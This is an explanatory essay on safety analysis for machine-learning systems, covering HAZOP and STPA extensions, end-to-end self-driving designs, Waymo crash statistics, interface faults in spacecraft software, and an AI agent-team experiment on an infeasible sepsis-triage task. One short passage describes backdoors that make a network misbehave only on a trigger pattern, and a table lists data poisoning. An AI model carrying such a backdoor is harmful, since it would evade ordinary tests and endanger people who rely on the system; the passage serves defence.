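Some familiar guide words acquire new meanings. "Less", which in a chemical plant could mean too little water, now means too little data. Qi and colleagues also add "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered, and "incapable" for data that nobody can label. These entries are typical of their tables:

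| Level | Node | Deviation | Consequence | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | data transmission | no action | erratic path | the sensor briefly sends no data | add acoustic guidance |
| Lifecycle | labelling | wrong label | low accuracy | a labeller makes a mistake | check the labels; keep accuracy on critical objects above X |
| Lifecycle | data collection | attacked | poisoned data | somebody contaminates the input data | check where the data came from |
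| Inner | feature extraction | imprecise extraction | wrong outputs | too few layers | use deeper layers |
| Inner | feature extraction | wrong extraction | wrong outputs | unsuitable kernel size | match the kernel size to the size of the dataset |

A *kernel* is the small grid of weights that a layer slides across an image to detect a pattern. Qi and colleagues call the consequences at the two lower levels *latent hazards*, because a bad label or an unsuitable kernel cannot hurt anyone until the vehicle acts on the result.

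The security entries are another reason to examine the development process. An attacker can plant a *backdoor*, which makes a network misbehave only when a particular pattern appears in its input. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include that pattern, so a record of where the data and the network came from may be better protection than a larger test.

The labelling row gives no value for X. In the braking example, engineers would get that value from the detector's safety requirement, so analysing labelling still depends on someone having set a requirement at the component's boundary.

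### Linking the levels

A list of latent hazards is useful for safety only if analysts can connect it to what the vehicle does. Qi and colleagues first propose connecting entries that share a guide word. "No localisation" at the lifecycle level suggests a link to "no action" at the system level, because a vehicle that can't determine its location may stop steering. Guide words with related meanings, such as "no" and "part of", also suggest links.

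This rule would often fail in the braking example. A *wrong* label that marks a wheelchair user as background leads to *no* box from the detector and then a *late* command to the brakes, so the guide word changes at every step. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of guide words is subjective and that their rule works only in the ideal case where analysts pick identical words. They are also inconsistent about the direction of causation. They explain low accuracy at the system level by faults in development, as one would expect, but elsewhere suggest that when two levels share a guide word, the higher-level deviation may be the main reason for the lower-level hazard.

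Their other proposal is a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows usually run from causes to effects. A table for each effect gives its probability under every combination of its causes. Suppose engineers think there is a 20% chance that the labelling rules overlook wheelchair users. The detector has a 50% chance of routinely missing these people if the rules overlook them, and a 5% chance otherwise. The overall chance that it routinely misses them is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 14%. If a test then shows that it does, the probability that the labelling rules overlooked them is 0.10 / 0.14, or 71%.

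That conclusion depends heavily on the first guess. If the engineers had started from 2% instead of 20%, the same test result would give only a 17% probability that the rules had overlooked wheelchair users, and the team would probably investigate something else first. Qi and colleagues use made-up probabilities to illustrate the method. They leave practical use as an open problem, since experts would have to supply both the arrows and the probabilities.

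### DeepSTPA

Qi and colleagues considered HAZOP easier to carry out and explain than STPA, but planned to try STPA next. Three of them, with new collaborators, published DeepSTPA in 2023. They first surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. In all 31, the smallest unit of analysis was a whole component, so none examined what happens inside a network.

DeepSTPA extends the control structure in the same two directions as HILLS. In its example of an automatic emergency braking system, the diagram includes the car, the development process and the layers of the learned model. The unsafe control actions range from the design of the reward in reinforcement learning to the choice of kernel size. DeepSTPA's developers go this deep because the root cause of a failure may lie there.

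The claim that DeepSTPA improves on STPA rests on a qualitative comparison table made by DeepSTPA's own developers. The table shows that DeepSTPA covers more subjects, which follows from its design. Only a different kind of study could establish that the additional entries lead engineers to real hazards they would otherwise have missed.

### Activities with owners and intended results

The extension into development is the stronger half of both methods. Collecting images, labelling them and training a network are much like the functions in an ordinary decomposition. Each activity has a team responsible for it, an output that colleagues can inspect, and an intended result that can be written down. For example, a supervisor can specify where a labeller must draw the bottom of the box around a pedestrian, even though nobody can specify how to recognise a pedestrian in pixels. Guide words work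 here because a deviation from such an instruction has a clear meaning.

Other researchers have applied older methods to these activities without much difficulty. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied FMEA and STPA, both unmodified, to an image generator. They examined how developers process the training data, how the model fits into a product with other models, and how artists use it. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who had built or evaluated such systems. Each analysis of one stage took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours. Together, the analyses revealed social and ethical problems as well as technical ones, although the researchers had little information about the model itself. They left the design of the model's architecture for future work.

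Their later study of three AI systems found a kind of loss scenario that recurs because development doesn't end at launch. Retraining, updates or wider use can change a system's behaviour faster than its owners revise their safeguards. If the braking system's developers retrain the detector every month, an analysis of last year's labelling rules may no longer apply.

In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) adapted process FMEA, which manufacturers use to identify how each step in making a product could go wrong. They divided machine learning into eleven steps, from requesting data to studying how the deployed model performs. A ready-made table lists failures, causes and remedies for each step and has a column for the person responsible. One entry covers data that arrive so late that the seasons have changed. A pedestrian detector, for example, might be trained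 on images of people in summer clothing and deployed in winter.

Some of the remedies in the table don't match the failures. The table lists automated tuning for the choice of an unsuitable learning algorithm, but tuning usually adjusts the settings of an algorithm already chosen. It lists data quality checks for delays in importing data. A team that used the table as a checklist, as Schmitt and colleagues propose, could complete both entries without fixing either problem.

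Setting priorities is also difficult. The analyst rates each failure for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three numbers. On ten-point scales, a labelling error that could kill a pedestrian might score 10 × 3 × 8 = 240, while slow data transfers that delay a release might score 4 × 8 × 8 = 256 and rank higher. Even rating severity requires knowledge from outside the development process, because a missing bounding box matters more in a braking system than in software that sorts holiday photographs.

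*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the method's developers, addresses this gap. It adds a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system before it examines any development step. Starting from system hazards brings the method closer to FHA and STPA. The paper also adds rating scales designed for machine learning and a step for constructing the correct answers or rewards from which the model learns. It illustrates the new steps with autonomous vehicles and a humanoid robot.

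ISO/PAS 8800 recommends a safety analysis of a dataset's requirements, design and implementation. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) explains how HAZOP, fault trees, FMEA and STPA could each be used in this analysis. For instance, the HAZOP guide word "no" might lead an analyst to notice that a dataset contains no pedestrians at night. One of the paper's sample requirements is for at least 10,000 images, all labelled. A set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 labelled fails this requirement because 1,500 images never went through the labelling process.

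Such requirements are easy to check but can be far removed from any hazard. Another sample requirement allows a labelled pedestrian to be at most 70% hidden. A dataset in which every pedestrian is in full view would meet it, yet a detector trained on that dataset might never recognise a child stepping out from behind a van. Abbaspour and colleagues tell reviewers to trace every dataset requirement back to a requirement on the AI system. Reviewers who did this in the braking example would probably notice that the dataset also needs a minimum number of partly hidden pedestrians.

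### What a layer is supposed to do

HAZOP assumes that a problem can arise only when something departs from the design's intent. This makes it difficult to apply to a layer of a trained network. Developers choose the layer's size and type, but training determines its contents, so no one has specified what the fourteenth layer, for example, should output for a given image.

The layer has no single correct output. Many networks replace negative values with zero after each layer and pass positive values on unchanged. In a simple network of this kind, an engineer could double all of one layer's weights and offsets and halve the weights of the next layer, and the network would output exactly the same boxes. The car would behave identically, even though the guide word "more" would apply to every positive output of the altered layer.

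Design choices such as kernel size are also neither right nor wrong by themselves. Two successive layers with 3 × 3 kernels, for example, cover the same 5 × 5 patch of the image as one layer with a 5 × 5 kernel. Remedies such as "use deeper layers" are general advice on building better networks, and Qi and colleagues don't trace them to a particular hazard. An engineer who follows the advice can't tell how many layers are enough, or whether the change helps with wheelchair users or only with people the detector already recognised.

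A design choice can sometimes be traced to a hazard on the road, but usually through the network as a whole. If the detector contains five layers that each halve the image's width and height, one cell of the final grid covers 32 × 32 pixels of the original image. A child one metre tall, standing 30 metres from the car in the braking example, is about 33 pixels tall in the image, or roughly the height of one cell. If tests show that the detector misses small children, the coarse grid is a plausible reason. Removing any one of the five halvings would double the detail, so no particular layer is at fault, and a useful requirement would cover the layers' combined effect.

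Qi and colleagues offer a partial answer to these objections. They assume that remedies at higher levels are easier, so analysts can stop before the inner level if they have found and dealt with every hazard. They analyse each layer separately in networks of up to five layers, and group the layers of larger networks into blocks with recognisable functions, such as feature extraction. They also suggest using explanation methods to locate the layers that contributed most to an error. Whether such blocks and explanations correspond to real functional parts is a question for interpretability research, which studies what trained networks compute.

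Some faults inside a network are also clear without a specification. One entry in HILLS is the "dying ReLU" problem, in which training takes such large steps that some of the network's units output zero for every image and stop learning. A developer can count these units and reduce the step size. But this remedy is a change to training, which already has an owner and an intended result, so the entry would fit just as well at the lifecycle level.

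### Later methods stop short of the layers

*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to continuing DeepSTPA's programme. It analyses a highway driving system across five stages, from designing training scenarios to deployment. The paper describes the analysis as reaching the model's "internal layers", but the units it examines are perception, navigation, and prediction and planning. Developers train these modules together, but each has a name, explicit interfaces and an intended function, so analysts can look for deviations from that function.

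The analysis links each unsafe control action to a hazard on the road. For example, training that leaves the perception module poor at detecting small obstacles can cause the car to lose its lane position or its safe distance from others. Kou and colleagues list three possible causes: too few examples, poor labels, and an architecture that extracts too little detail from small objects. They then require an architecture that examines the image at several scales. Like "use deeper layers", this requirement concerns the inside of a network, but it comes from a named hazard, and testers can check whether it helps.

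STPA's four types of unsafe control action are less helpful for development than for driving. Eight of the 14 examples that Kou and colleagues present fall under "provided improperly", and none involves a wrong duration. Some describe a bad result, such as inaccurate predictions of lane changes, without identifying the command that produced it. The examples are a selection, so the full analysis may be more varied. Kou and colleagues conclude that ordinary STPA would have missed most of these problems, but they compare the methods by rating them in a table, as DeepSTPA's developers did.

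Other researchers who cite DeepSTPA have not adopted it. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes it as a method for lifecycle failures and places it outside the study's scope. *RL-STPA* divides the mission instead of the network. The researchers split a simulated delivery drone's flight into three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They train one network for the entire flight, then test it on each phase separately, looking for conditions in which it fails.

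In the obstacle phase, the drone had to fly around a tree. It succeeded in every trial in still air, in 95% of trials in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, and in 55% at twice that wind speed. The researchers concluded that training had included too little wind, and added training at each wind speed. The drone had also flown closer to the tree than its limit of 0.25 metres, even in still air, so they changed the reward to penalise this. Both changes concern training activities, and the researchers identified them without assigning a function to any layer. They did not publish the retraining results, so it is not known whether the changes worked. They judged the original drone safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, despite its failures at that speed.

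## The case for testing the whole system

The researchers found the drone's weakness in wind by running simulated flights and counting failures, without explaining what happened inside the network. Some engineers would base most of the safety evidence for a learned system on such tests. They argue that once a single network turns sensor data into actions, a list of functions no longer describes the system, so the evidence has to come from how the whole system behaves.

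Such tests can help even with the braking example, which does have separate functions. A tester who drives the car towards a dummy pedestrian would notice it braking in pulses, even if nobody had realised that braking tilts the camera. The conflict over the brake pedal is harder to find this way, because it appears only if the tester presses the pedal lightly during automatic braking.

### Modular and end-to-end designs

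Early self-driving cars resembled the braking example on a larger scale. Engineers built separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, and specified what passed between them. An *end-to-end* design replaces these modules with one network that takes in sensor data and outputs steering and acceleration. An end-to-end version of the braking example would turn images and car speed directly into a braking command, without producing bounding boxes, counting detections or calculating distance.

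Tesla switched to this design from a modular one, even though the modular one was easier to debug. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said in the conference talk *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025) that the interface between perception and planning is "very ill-defined" and can lose critical information. In the braking example, function 2.3 might discard every box with a confidence below 0.5. If it detected a pedestrian at 0.45 in ten successive frames, none of those detections would reach the tracker, although ten weak detections might be a good reason to slow down. An end-to-end network could learn to use them. Elluswamy also argued that programmers cannot write down all the value judgements in driving, such as when to enter the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle.

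Tesla still trains its network to produce some of the old intermediate outputs, including detections of vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries. Developers use these outputs for debugging, and training on them can help the network learn, but only the control actions determine what the car does.

Wayve, a London company, also uses one network in place of hand-designed interfaces. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, said in the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that adding a rule-based system to a learned one often combines the disadvantages of both. Kendall does not think more data will be enough, and he wants an architecture that supports a behavioural safety case, meaning an argument based on how the system drives.

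The self-driving car company Waymo has merged many specialised models into a few large ones, but not into a single network. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the parts of its model exchange *embeddings*, lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout in a form engineers can read. Waymo includes these outputs so it can check decisions while the car is driving, run realistic simulations efficiently and evaluate the results.

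Waymo's head of onboard software said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety requirements at its scale. Waymo has not published the comparison behind this statement. Axios also points out that stricter safety standards would favour Waymo over newer rivals.

The designs differ less than the companies' descriptions suggest. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo researcher Dragomir Anguelov explaining that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, not an architecture. When the model predicts the wrong action, training adjusts every module that contributed, including those that process sensor data. The modules can remain separate, so engineers can still test whether the perception module finds every object in a scene.

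An analyst could draw Waymo's model as a diagram with a few large functions and apply guide words to the list of objects that the planner receives. But the planner also receives embeddings, which nobody can define in a data dictionary, so it can receive wrong information even when the list of objects is correct.

### Losing a place to attach a check

Removing a designed interface removes the mismatches that could occur there. An end-to-end braking system has no separate detector and tracker whose requirements could conflict, but it might still fail to brake for someone walking behind parked cars.

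It also gives engineers one fewer place to check the system. Without a bounding box, they can't require its lower edge to be within 5 pixels of the pedestrian's feet, reject a box outside the image or write a contract between the detector and tracker. They can still check the commands, for example by blocking sharp steering at high speed. But to detect a missing braking command, a check needs separate information about the pedestrian, perhaps from a radar or a second network.

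Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks paths that risk a collision. This layer also uses AI, so it needs its own safety evidence. A second system can also disagree with the first, and Sadat, Casas and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that it is hard to decide which to trust when developers train a fail-safe separately. If a radar reports an obstacle and the driving network does not, the designers must have decided in advance whether to risk braking unnecessarily or hitting someone.

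Tesla's cars run the same network on two chips, which check each other. This protects against a failed chip, but both copies are likely to miss the same pedestrian.

### Miles without a death

With fewer places to check the parts, developers depend more on the record of the whole car. Suppose deaths occur independently at an average rate of λ per mile. The chance of no deaths in *n* miles is then e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which a record with no deaths would have only a 5% chance:

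e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / n, or about 3 / n

In 2016, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used the same rule that gave 30,000 pedestrian encounters for a failure rate of one in 10,000. It started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. No fleet had come close to that distance at the time.

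A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two deaths would raise it to about 580 million. Even a fleet whose true death rate was half the human rate would probably fail the original test, because it would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none. A death during the test is therefore weak evidence that a fleet is more dangerous than human drivers.

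### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. That is almost RAND's figure, but the company does not yet compare deaths separately, because it considers the distance too short for a statistically significant result in the areas where it drives. It compares more frequent outcomes instead:

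| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The difference in the first row corresponds to about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 predicted from the benchmark. Luck is unlikely to explain this, since the 95% upper limit for a count of 3 is about 9. Waymo's cars were also in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with a predicted 93.

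Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with the US road safety regulator. The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding motorways. Waymo weights this benchmark towards the areas where its cars drive most.

The benchmark for crashes with any injury includes an adjustment for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without it, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The other two benchmarks have no such adjustment, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, used similar methods for the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo publishes its data so that other researchers can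 repeat the calculations.

The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison does not show that the cars outperform a sober, attentive person. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day. Still, the difference is so large that these limitations are unlikely to explain all of it.

Tesla's published evidence is much weaker. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, a talk from June 2026, Elluswamy said that over 10 billion miles, driving with Tesla's software was twice as safe as driving manually with active safety features. He did not explain how Tesla calculated this. Most of the cars running the software belong to customers who can take over, so the figure measures how safely a person and a network drive together. Drivers may also switch the software off when they don't trust it.

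Waymo's record is strong evidence that a largely learned system can drive safely, but not that whole-system testing can replace hazard analysis. Waymo approves each software release through a safety case, for which it divides possible hazards into categories and sets acceptance criteria. It treats crash data as a later check on that process. The best whole-system evidence therefore comes from a developer that also analyses hazards and keeps intermediate outputs.

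### New software and unseen situations

One objection to relying on mileage is that changing the software weakens the earlier evidence. A retrained network may behave differently in any situation, and Waymo's figures combine many releases. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total and that separate figures for each release would be less certain.

A fleet driving four million miles a week would need about 16 months to reach 275 million miles. If the developers released new software every month, each version would cover about 17 million miles. That is too few to learn much about deaths, but enough to detect some changes in injury crashes. At Waymo's current rate there would be about 11 injury crashes a month, so a version twice as dangerous would have about 23. Developers could discover such a problem, but only after people had been hurt.

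Developers replay old failures to find problems earlier. In one of Elluswamy's examples, a Tesla passed too close to a person walking a dog at night, and the driver intervened. Tesla later ran newer software on a simulation of the same scene and confirmed that the car left more room. A collection of such scenes can detect the return of a known fault, but not a new one.

Rare situations are a second difficulty. If a fault causes a death once in 500 million miles on average, there is a 58% chance that it causes none in 271 million miles. Some conditions are missing from the data altogether. The cities in Waymo's data have no appreciable snowfall, so the results don't cover driving in snow.

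Developers use simulation to fill these gaps. In an *open-loop* simulation, the car drives through a recording and the other vehicles repeat what they originally did, so if the car brakes, the driver behind does not react. Waymo therefore considers *closed-loop* simulation, in which other road users respond to the car, essential. Tesla's closed-loop simulator is a neural network that generates video for all the car's cameras from the previous scene and the car's latest action. Engineers can make another vehicle cut in front and see how the driving software responds.

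Simulation can also provide evidence about deaths before a fleet has driven enough miles to measure them directly. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

These results are reliable only if the simulator is accurate. In the braking example, if the simulator kept the camera level, the simulated car would never brake in pulses. A learned simulator can also have the same gaps as the driving network, because Tesla trains both on the same data. If wheelchair users are missing from that data, the simulator may never generate one, and the tests may not reveal that the driving network fails to detect them.

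### Finding what to fix

Even with a reliable test result, developers may not know what to change. If the modular braking system hits a dummy, an engineer can check whether the detector produced a box, whether the tracker confirmed it and what distance function 4 calculated. With an end-to-end version, the engineer has only the images, the speed and the fact that the system didn't command braking.

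Elluswamy replies that developers can use the network's additional outputs to trace a wrong action to what the network failed to understand. If its list of objects omitted the pedestrian, that would be a useful clue. But the network might correctly list the pedestrian and still not brake, because the command doesn't have to depend on the list. Sadat and colleagues noted that an earlier planner that shared one internal representation between several tasks could produce contradictory estimates.

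Kendall thinks it naive to expect a single cause for a complex machine's behaviour. Developers can instead add similar scenes to the training data and test again. This may fix the failure they saw, but without knowing its cause they can't tell which other situations would produce the same failure. For example, if the car passed too close to the person with the dog because it was dark, other pedestrians are at risk at night, but if the dog's lead was the problem, far fewer are.

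### Interfaces outside the network

An end-to-end network has no designed interfaces between perception and planning, but it still has interfaces with everything outside it, including the driver. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026) describes a Wayve car steering itself through central London while the driver's hands rest on his lap. The driver and the software can both control the car, so they could conflict, as in the brake pedal example.

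Maps are another such interface. Waymo uses high-definition maps as an additional input, and Tesla's network receives map and navigation data, while Wayve avoids high-definition maps. If the map shows an open lane and the cameras show traffic cones, the network has to give more weight to one of them. Waymo's cars can also ask remote staff for information in unusual situations. The guide word "late" applies to the staff's answers, because a police officer may close a lane while a remote worker is answering a question about it.

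Other road users have to infer the network's plans from the car's movements. In Waymo's data, the smallest significant reduction in injury crashes is for rear-end crashes. There were 88 of these, almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, while the benchmark predicts 169. The totals do not show which vehicle was in front, or whether any of the cars had braked unnecessarily, which is the second hazard in the braking example.

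Organisations also have interfaces with each other. Under a partnership described by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, carmakers will supply vehicles, Wayve will supply the driving software, and Uber will own and operate the fleet. If Uber fitted tyres that lengthened the stopping distance, Wayve's network might brake too late even though the network had not changed. An analyst can identify that hazard from a diagram of the companies, without knowing the network's internal structure.

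## Are hazards concentrated at interfaces?

If Uber's tyres made Wayve's network brake too late, each company could still have met its own requirements. Cases like this are easy to invent and not hard to find, but they show only that interface hazards exist. An analyst deciding where to search first also needs to know how common these hazards are, which depends on what counts as one.

Engineers use the term "interface hazard" for three situations. In a *wrong-form* hazard, one part sends data in a form that another part misreads. In an *assumption conflict*, the data arrive as specified, but the parts depend on assumptions about each other or their surroundings that can't all be true. In a *wider interaction*, the harm comes from a feedback loop or a shared influence that runs through several parts, so inspecting a single connection wouldn't reveal it.

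| Kind | In the braking example | Evidence that it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong form | the camera team changes the units of the exposure setting, and the detector misreads the new numbers | counts of faults that engineers traced to one connection |
| Assumption conflict | the detector finds pedestrians in 60% of frames, but the tracker needs three detections in a row | root causes in which both teams followed their own specifications |
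| Wider interaction | braking tilts the camera, which changes the distance estimate and releases the brakes | experiments that keep the parts the same and change only how they are combined |

### What a fault count can show

Hazards are concentrated at interfaces if interfaces have more than their share of them, so a count needs a baseline. The function-by-function search of the braking example had 54 entries, 36 for flows and 18 for functions. If hazards fell evenly across the entries, two-thirds of them would concern flows. A count that put 40% of faults at interfaces would then be a reason to spend less time on the flows. Measured against lines of code, the same 40% would look heavily concentrated, because only a small part of most programs passes data between modules.

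The proportion of faults at interfaces also depends on when engineers count them. Suppose a new system has 80 faults inside its functions and 20 at its interfaces. Tests of the separate components remove three-quarters of the internal faults but can't reveal any of the interface faults. When the engineers assemble the system, 20 faults of each kind remain, so the interface share has risen from 20% to 50% only because the earlier tests removed internal faults.

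Learned components change this calculation. A programmer can usually correct a fault found in conventional code, but developers who find that a detector misses one frame in ten may have to accept much of that error rate. If component testing removed only a quarter of the internal faults, 60 would remain alongside the 20 at interfaces, and interfaces would account for 25% of the remaining faults. A project's fault database may not even record the detector's misses, because no line of code is wrong. Counts from conventional software therefore probably overstate the share of the danger that lies at interfaces in a system with a learned component.

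### Errors in spacecraft software

Robyn Lutz, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made one such count in 1993 for the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She studied errors that engineers found during integration and system testing. According to *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a summary of her paper, 87 of Voyager's errors and 122 of Galileo's were safety-related, meaning their effects could have been significant or catastrophic.

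Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake that caused it, and then to the weakness in the development process that made the mistake likely. She divided the faults into four types. In a behavioural fault, the software performs a function but not as the requirements specify. In an operating fault, it omits something it should do. A conditional fault is nearly always a wrong value in a condition or limit. An interface fault is an incorrect interaction with another component.

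Behavioural faults made up 52% of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 47% on Galileo. Interface faults were one of three other types that made up the rest, so they were a minority on Voyager and very probably on Galileo too. On this evidence, an analyst who examined only the interfaces would have missed at least half of Voyager's safety-related errors.

The human mistakes behind the faults are stronger evidence that hazards concentrate at interfaces. Lutz found that safety-related interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between a development team and other groups, often between software developers and systems engineers, rather than within the team. Behind these mistakes she found undocumented hardware behaviour and interface specifications that nobody had written down or passed on. The software developers worked from false assumptions about the equipment around their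 program, which is how assumption conflicts arise.

Some faults that Lutz classed under other types also involved an interface. Operating faults, for example, were often missing checks on whether incoming data were reasonable. If a detector sends a confidence of 1.7 and the tracker accepts it, an engineer could attribute the fault to the detector's wrong output, the tracker's missing check or the connection between them.

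The other main source was missing requirements, which played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors in recognising what the software had to do. Lutz still advised engineers to focus on the interfaces between the software and the rest of the system, because these were a major source of safety-related errors. This is a weaker claim than saying that the errors were concentrated there, and she could count only the errors that component tests had missed.

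### What happened after launch

In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski later analysed the 189 most critical reports of in-flight problems from seven spacecraft. Operators write a report whenever a spacecraft behaves unexpectedly, whether or not anything is defective. Integration tests had already removed many interface faults before flight.

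Engineers changed the flight software in response to 44 of the 189 reports. Fifteen changes affected only the code, nine corrected the design logic, and eleven added a new requirement. Seven of the new requirements dealt with rare events, such as debris that temporarily prevented a spacecraft from working out its position. The other four compensated for hardware failures or limitations.

Lutz and Mikulski's companion paper, *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, compared these reports with 326 from tests of the Mars Exploration Rovers. Engineers learned something new about the requirements, or found that someone had misunderstood them, in 65 of the test reports (20%) and 25 of the flight reports (13%). During testing, new requirements came most often from subtle dependencies between software components or between software and hardware, such as a component having to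 wait for a motor to complete its first movement. In flight, new requirements came from rare events and deteriorating hardware.

This change in causes would be expected if integration testing finds and removes interface faults. But the comparison is imperfect, because the two sets of reports came from different spacecraft and the flight set included only critical reports. A rare event can also involve an interface. In one flight report, the software requested data just as the data became unavailable, and several components lost synchronisation. In another, an antenna caused noise in nearby sensors, and the inaccurate readings made the spacecraft reset parts unnecessarily. This hazard resembles the heating vent that fogs a camera lens, because no data flow connected the antenna to the sensors.

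Some of the reports described software that was working correctly. A tester sent commands to a component that was switched off and expected it to reject them. The commands took effect when the component restarted, as its requirements specified. On one spacecraft, "deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover. In 22 of the test reports, engineers concluded that somebody had misunderstood the requirements, so they changed nothing. A count of software faults would leave out these misunderstandings, although an operator with the same misunderstanding could endanger a mission.

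### Counts from other software

Studies of ground-based software gave similar results. IfSQ's *Software Errors and Complexity*, a summary of a 1984 study, attributes 39% of all errors to internal interfaces, where routines in a program communicate. *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (1991) covered about 700 errors in four commercial products for measurement and control. It identified four main ways errors arose. Two involved misunderstandings of the specifications between hardware and software, and the other two of what a module or the whole system was supposed to do.

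Other evidence that hazards concentrate at interfaces comes from a category that also includes functions. NASA (2013) published an account of a review that found 130 root causes of trouble with spacecraft software. Most came from "inadequate understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface", and few from coding mistakes. The account concludes that "it's all about the interfaces", but misunderstanding what a tracker should do is a different mistake from misunderstanding what the detector will send it, and finding each requires a different search.

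Accident reports can't be used to determine what proportion of hazards arise at interfaces either. Leveson found that several reports on spacecraft accidents implicated the software without investigating how its developers had worked. An investigator who stops at "software error" can't tell whether two teams held conflicting assumptions.

These studies support the view that interfaces are a major source of errors in conventional software, and perhaps the most neglected one, since component tests don't reach them. They don't support the stronger claim that most hazards arise there. They also count errors without measuring the harm each could cause, beyond separating safety-related or critical errors from the rest.

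### Accidents that fit several descriptions

In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. Part of its guidance software came from Ariane 4. Easterbrook (2005) explains that engineers had left one calculation unprotected against numerical overflow to keep the processor's workload below 80%. Their analysis for Ariane 4 had indicated that the overflow was physically impossible.

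The calculation overflowed on Ariane 5, and the guidance units shut down. Their designers had assumed that any fault would be a random hardware error, which a backup unit would survive, but the backup ran the same software and so had the same fault. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and turned the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

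Reading a diagnostic message as flight data is a wrong-form hazard. Relying on Ariane 4's flight conditions is an assumption conflict, and so is expecting a backup to survive a fault that both units share. *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016) notes that the reused code had no mechanism to store, inspect or validate the assumption about the rocket's physical environment. Without that record, an engineer comparing the two rockets' data formats would have had no reason to suspect a problem. An investigator could therefore count this one accident as one, two or three interface faults, or as a single internal fault if they recorded only the unprotected calculation.

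The same difficulty arises with learned perception. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software kept changing its classification of Herzberg, and each change discarded the tracking history it needed to predict her path. This was one of the problems that contributed to the crash.

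The system in the braking example could fail in a similar way. Suppose the tracker counts only consecutive detections with the same label. A person pushing a bicycle appears in six successive frames, which the detector labels "pedestrian", "pedestrian", "cyclist", "pedestrian", "pedestrian" and "cyclist". The detector has found the person in every frame, and its boxes may all be correct, but the car doesn't brake because the tracker's count never reaches three.

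An engineer could attribute the unstable labels to the detector, which would be a fault inside a function. It is equally reasonable to say that the tracker's designer assumed an object keeps its label, while the detector classifies each image separately. The problem is easier to fix under the second diagnosis, because a tracker that connects successive boxes without using the label would confirm the person after three frames. Improving the labels would require more training, and the detector would probably still make some mistakes.

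### Giving one task to a team

Counting past faults can't separate the effect of dividing a system from other causes. With AI agents, researchers can test that effect directly by giving the same task to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. If the team does worse, the division is the likely cause.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents used 400 patient records to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The researchers tested each program on another 100 records, 28 of which were sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

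No program could catch 95% of the cases and stay within the budget. Catching that many means treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of $1,445 or more, but the budget allows for at most 14, which would miss at least half the cases. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, and the researchers measured whether a team chose differently from an agent working alone.

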